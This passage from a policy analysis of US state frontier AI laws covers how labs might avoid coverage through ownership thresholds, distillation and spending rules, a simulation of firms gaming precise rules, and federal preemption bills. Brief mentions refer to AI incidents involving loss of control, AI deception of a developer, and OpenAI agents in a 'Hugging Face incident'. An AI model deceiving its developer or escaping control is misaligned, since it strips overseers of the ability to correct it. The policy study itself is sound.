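The states could presume that anyone with at least, say, 25 percent of a developer's votes controls it, and let the investor prove otherwise. If a lab had $40 million in revenue and a backer with $10 billion in revenue held 30 percent of its votes, the lab would be a large frontier developer unless the backer showed that it had no real power over management. Insurance law presumes control at 10 percent. At that threshold, three funds with 12 percent each would all be presumed to control the same lab, although none could outvote the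 other two.

Investors could avoid any percentage threshold by staying just below it, so the backer could buy 24.9 percent instead of 30. The definition should therefore also cover anyone who can direct the developer's management by contract or other means.

Lawmakers could address artificial steps by borrowing a rule from California's privacy act, which disregards the intermediate stages of a transaction split up to avoid the law. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and gives it to a sister company, which adds 2 × 10^25. Under such a rule, an assessor could treat the two stages as a single run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations. California would benefit most, because its AI law lacks the "acting in concert" wording found in the New York and Illinois laws.

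An anti-avoidance clause would be difficult to apply because purpose is hard to prove. A developer that finds a more efficient training method and finishes below 10^26 operations has done nothing artificial, even if it welcomes the legal result. A fair clause would cover only steps with no substantial purpose other than avoiding a duty. It would probably not cover a group that spins off its lab to raise money and sheds some duties in the process.

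### Compute supplied by another model

A rule that counts a teacher model's compute toward the student's total could include only the operations the teacher used to write the training text, or also the operations used to train the teacher. Counting only the writing left the student in the earlier example at 1.83 × 10^25 operations, far below the state threshold. If training the teacher took 1.02 × 10^26 operations, including them raises the total to about 1.2 × 10^26, which makes the student a frontier model.

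Only the broader count closes the gap, but without a minimum size it would cover too many models. If a hobbyist trained a tiny model on a few pages of a frontier model's output, the tiny model would count as a frontier model too. New York's original law avoided this by requiring the student model to cost more than $5 million. A minimum doesn't help an outside company that can't find out how much compute the teacher model used, so the law would also need a presumption or a duty on the teacher's developer to disclose the figure.

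A statutory clause that names only distillation may also be too narrow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, warns that other techniques could produce small models that are just as powerful. A clause covering any model that derives most of its abilities from a frontier model would be broader but harder to apply.

The European Union has an alternative test for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out how much compute the original used, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. The rule is in guidelines and not in the AI Act itself, so the Commission can change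 it without new legislation.

A one-third rule produces sensible results in the American examples. Company B, which added 3 × 10^25 operations to company A's model of 8 × 10^25, added 37.5 percent and would be responsible for the result. The student who spent $50 adjusting a downloaded frontier model would have no duties. However, a company that added 2.6 × 10^25 operations to A's model would stay just under a third, although the total would be 1.06 × 10^26. The states could reduce this problem by adding together all the modifications that one company makes to the same model.

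The one-third rule doesn't cover distillation, because the student is a new model, not a modified teacher. The EU Act separately addresses part of that problem by counting synthetic data generation toward training compute. That would bring the student model described above to 1.83 × 10^25, over the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 for models with systemic risk.

### Testing spending or capability

A spending test would cover labs that rely on investors' money rather than sales. Michigan's H.B. 4668, as CSIS describes it, covers a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing for all its models over the previous 12 months. A lab with no sales would be covered if it paid $139 million for one run of 10^26 operations, at the earlier illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. At $1 per chip-hour, the same run would cost about $70 million and,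 on its own, fall below the $100 million threshold. Lawmakers would have to adjust the threshold regularly and specify how a company that owns its chips should price their use.

A spending test can reach developers with little revenue only if it replaces the revenue test or serves as an alternative to it. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, requires developers to meet both tests. A developer is in the "large" tier only if it has more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in certain expenditures, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A further tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in expenditures. A lab with $2 billion in qualifying expenditures and no revenue would not be in the large tier, but it would be if the bill required developers to meet only one of the two tests.

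Lowering the compute threshold would cover more models, but it is a less targeted remedy. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's estimates as of May 2026 put three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Using the EU's threshold of 10^25 would have covered about six times as many models on that list, but it would still miss a small model with an unusual ability.

The EU lets its AI Office designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones. Designation is flexible, but a developer can't know before training whether the office will choose its model, and the office needs staff who can test models. The states could keep compute as the ordinary test, designate only models already in use, and give the developer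 a deadline to comply.

### Fining smaller developers

Extending the main penalties to all frontier developers needs the least drafting. A legislature could delete the word "large" from the penalty section and set a lower maximum for smaller companies, without adding any new duty. The main drawback is the legal risk to startups, although a startup that files its reports would face little risk.

The maximum fine shouldn't depend on revenue alone. A limit of 2 percent of revenue would allow an $800,000 fine for a lab with $40 million in revenue, but no fine for a lab with no revenue and $2 billion in the bank. A fixed maximum, such as $250,000 per violation, would apply to both.

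### Revising definitions, and a simulation of firms that learn

Periodic revision is meant to keep all these tests current. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026), a computer simulation, gives some reason to doubt that revision is enough. The study concerns rules precise enough for software to check. Such rules prevent honest mistakes, but they may make it easier for firms to find the limits of what is allowed.

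Each run of the simulation contains 80 firms and lasts 240 rounds. In every round, each firm picks one of seven strategies, ranging from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Firms learn by trial and error which strategies make money, and they copy profitable competitors. The study compares five kinds of regulation, with 30 runs of each. It measures how many firms end up just inside the legal limit and how much harm consumers suffer, on a scale with no real-world unit.

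| Regulation | Firms just inside the limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed rules | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Precise, fixed rules | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Precise rules, revised when harm or clustering rises | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Precise rules, revised by a regulator that learns by trial and error | 38.2% | 0.183 |
| Precise rules, revised and combined with random audits and checks on harm | 38.0% | 0.177 |

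Ordinary revision reduced harm a little but had no reliable effect on clustering, because firms moved to the edge of the new rule. The learning regulator did better, but it changed the rules about 13 times as much as ordinary revision. The last design worked best, without raising the expected number of audits. Most of its benefit came from the checks on harm. Removing them raised harm to 0.197, while removing the random element from audits raised it only to 0.179. Under the last design, 80 percent of firms still used strategies close to or beyond the limit, down from 87 percent under precise, fixed rules.

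These figures are weak evidence of how often real firms behave this way. The study's author chose the cost and harm of each strategy, and assumed that precise rules make firms adjust faster and copy each other more. Those assumptions produce much of the result. When the simulation made only the regulator's measurements more precise, 37.6 percent of firms clustered at the limit, close to the figure for vague rules. The reported significance tests describe variation between random runs of the model and are not evidence about any industry. The simulation also leaves out courts and lobbying, and it models 80 competing firms, while there are only a handful of large AI developers.

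The study does support a narrower point, that firms that learn can defeat a regulator who only moves the threshold. If California raised or lowered its compute threshold each year, a developer could still plan its training runs to finish at 95 percent of the new limit. A state could instead check outcomes, for instance by reviewing any model that passes a stated test of hacking ability, whatever its training compute. Xufeng He recommends that such a check normally trigger a review rather than automatic liability, and that the developer be able to contest it.

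The simulation also separates what firms do from what the regulator can measure. If better logs showed three developers at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, those developers might have moved there to avoid the law or been there all along without anyone knowing. With so few developers, an assessor would need their planning documents to tell which had happened.

### What officials can do without new statutes

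New York has the most room to act, because its new office can write rules on points the act leaves open. One such rule could set how detailed a framework must be, which would address a problem already raised about California's law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) argues that a company can comply there by publishing a document that covers each required item only nominally, and cites xAI's "barebones framework" as an example. For both practical and constitutional reasons, however, Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise California software companies as rigorously as a federal department could.

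The office is also new. It got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Governor Hochul said at the time that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI. The amended RAISE Act contains no such requirement, and the office can only implement the act, so it would probably need new legislation to impose one.

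A New York rule could also create a new difference between the states. If the office presumed that anyone with at least 25 percent of a company's votes controls it, the lab with the 30 percent backer would be large in New York, but its status in California and Illinois would remain unsettled.

California's Department of Technology can only recommend such changes in its yearly reports, and the legislature would have to adopt them. Illinois officials have even less power over the audit. Bullock argues that because the act gives no explicit power to make rules, audit quality will depend on phrases such as "generally accepted auditing standards". He expects auditors to compete for clients by being undemanding, since the companies they audit choose and pay them.

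The states could share information more easily than they could align their rules. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for confidential safety reports. Narayan is concerned that serious risks may appear in models that developers run only internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, were copies of an unreleased research model.

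Sharing reports would help with several of the earlier problems, because California could learn of an incident that a developer reported to New York within 72 hours, and officials could compare the accounts a developer gave to different states. The platform wouldn't reveal an incident that the developer never reported anywhere. It would also expose sensitive details, perhaps including unfixed security flaws, to more people, so each state receiving the reports would have to be able to keep them confidential under its own public records law.

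### One federal rule or several state laws

The White House and much of the industry want Congress to replace the state laws. The administration's March 2026 framework calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would let states keep their general laws, such as those against fraud. *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation*, from the Center for Data Innovation, argued in January 2026 that New York's law added friction despite its similarity to California's. That criticism predates the March amendment, which removed many of the differences.

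Others think the states are already producing a national standard. OpenAI calls the convergence of state laws "reverse federalism". Danny Tobey of the law firm DLA Piper told the Cybersecurity Law Report that the California and New York laws could be the "bones of a consensus approach" in federal legislation. Melissa Faragasso of Cleary Gottlieb, quoted in *New York's RAISE Act Signals a Push Toward State-Level AI Safety Standards*, sees an effort to avoid the kind of fragmentation found in state privacy law.

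CSIS attributes the convergence to the many companies, academics and advocacy groups that took part in drafting both the state bills and the EU's code of practice. The strictest proposals failed, and the ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. The convergence is therefore weaker evidence that the shared rules are adequate, since they may only be what the largest developers were willing to accept. CSIS calls the most widely accepted measures a minimum common denominator.

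A uniform federal rule could fix that minimum in place. If training compute kept doubling every six months, the largest runs would grow 64-fold during a three-year ban on state laws. Bullock shares this concern about losing state laws but still wants Congress to act, because federal agencies have far more experience writing detailed technical rules. He would accept federal requirements for audits, transparency and incident reporting if they replaced only the equivalent state duties.

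### The federal bills

Congress has so far rejected or delayed every attempt to override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A narrower House draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would for three years prohibit state laws "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model.

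The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. A safety framework falls largely within that definition. A state could argue that incident reports about a released model concern later activities, which the draft leaves to the states. Trahan's office says the three state laws would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thinks a court would probably override more than those three laws, and notes that no existing federal statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating".

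The draft would close some gaps in the state laws and open others:

- **Incidents.** Theft of a model's weights or a loss of control would no longer need to cause injury before it became reportable. But the draft leaves out deception of the developer altogether.
- **Modifications.** The Commerce Department could write criteria for when a modification is "substantial", a decision that the state laws leave mainly to developers.
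- **Fines.** Each day would count as a separate violation, so a document published 30 days late could cost up to $30 million.
- **Registration.** Developers would not have to file lists of their owners, as they must in New York and Illinois.
- **Smaller developers.** A company would need more than $50 million in gross revenue to be a frontier developer at all.

The last change matters most for avoidance. A well-funded lab with no sales would have no federal frontier duties under the draft, and the ban on state laws could remove its basic state duties too. Congress could prevent this by dropping the $50 million minimum or letting states regulate developers that the federal law doesn't cover.

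Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, then introduced the FRONTIER Act as a separate bill on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees that day, and it had gone no further by September. That month, Senate negotiators were working on a different draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

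Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that by the end of November Congress was also considering a federal "floor". A floor normally sets a minimum that states may exceed, so Illinois could keep its audit, but developers would get less uniformity than under the single rulebook the trade group wants. Until one of these bills passes, an assessor should apply the state laws as they stand.

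### Bills in other states

More states may act before Congress does. Massachusetts's S. 2630 follows California's law, using the same compute and revenue tests, and does not require audits. Michigan's H.B. 4668 uses the spending test described above, requires outside audits and lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS judged in mid-2026 that the Michigan bill was not close to approval. If both bills passed as written, a lab with no sales and a $139 million training run would have only the basic duties in Massachusetts but the full set in Michigan.

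Virginia enacted a law in 2026 that orders a study of independent verifiers instead of licensing them, as earlier versions of the bill would have done, the Future of Privacy Forum reports. In New York, a proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" would require independent, state-licensed audits, give regulators more power to examine how companies develop models, and possibly limit companies' computing, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). A limit on computing would go well beyond the three existing laws and give developers a much stronger reason to move training runs out of the state.
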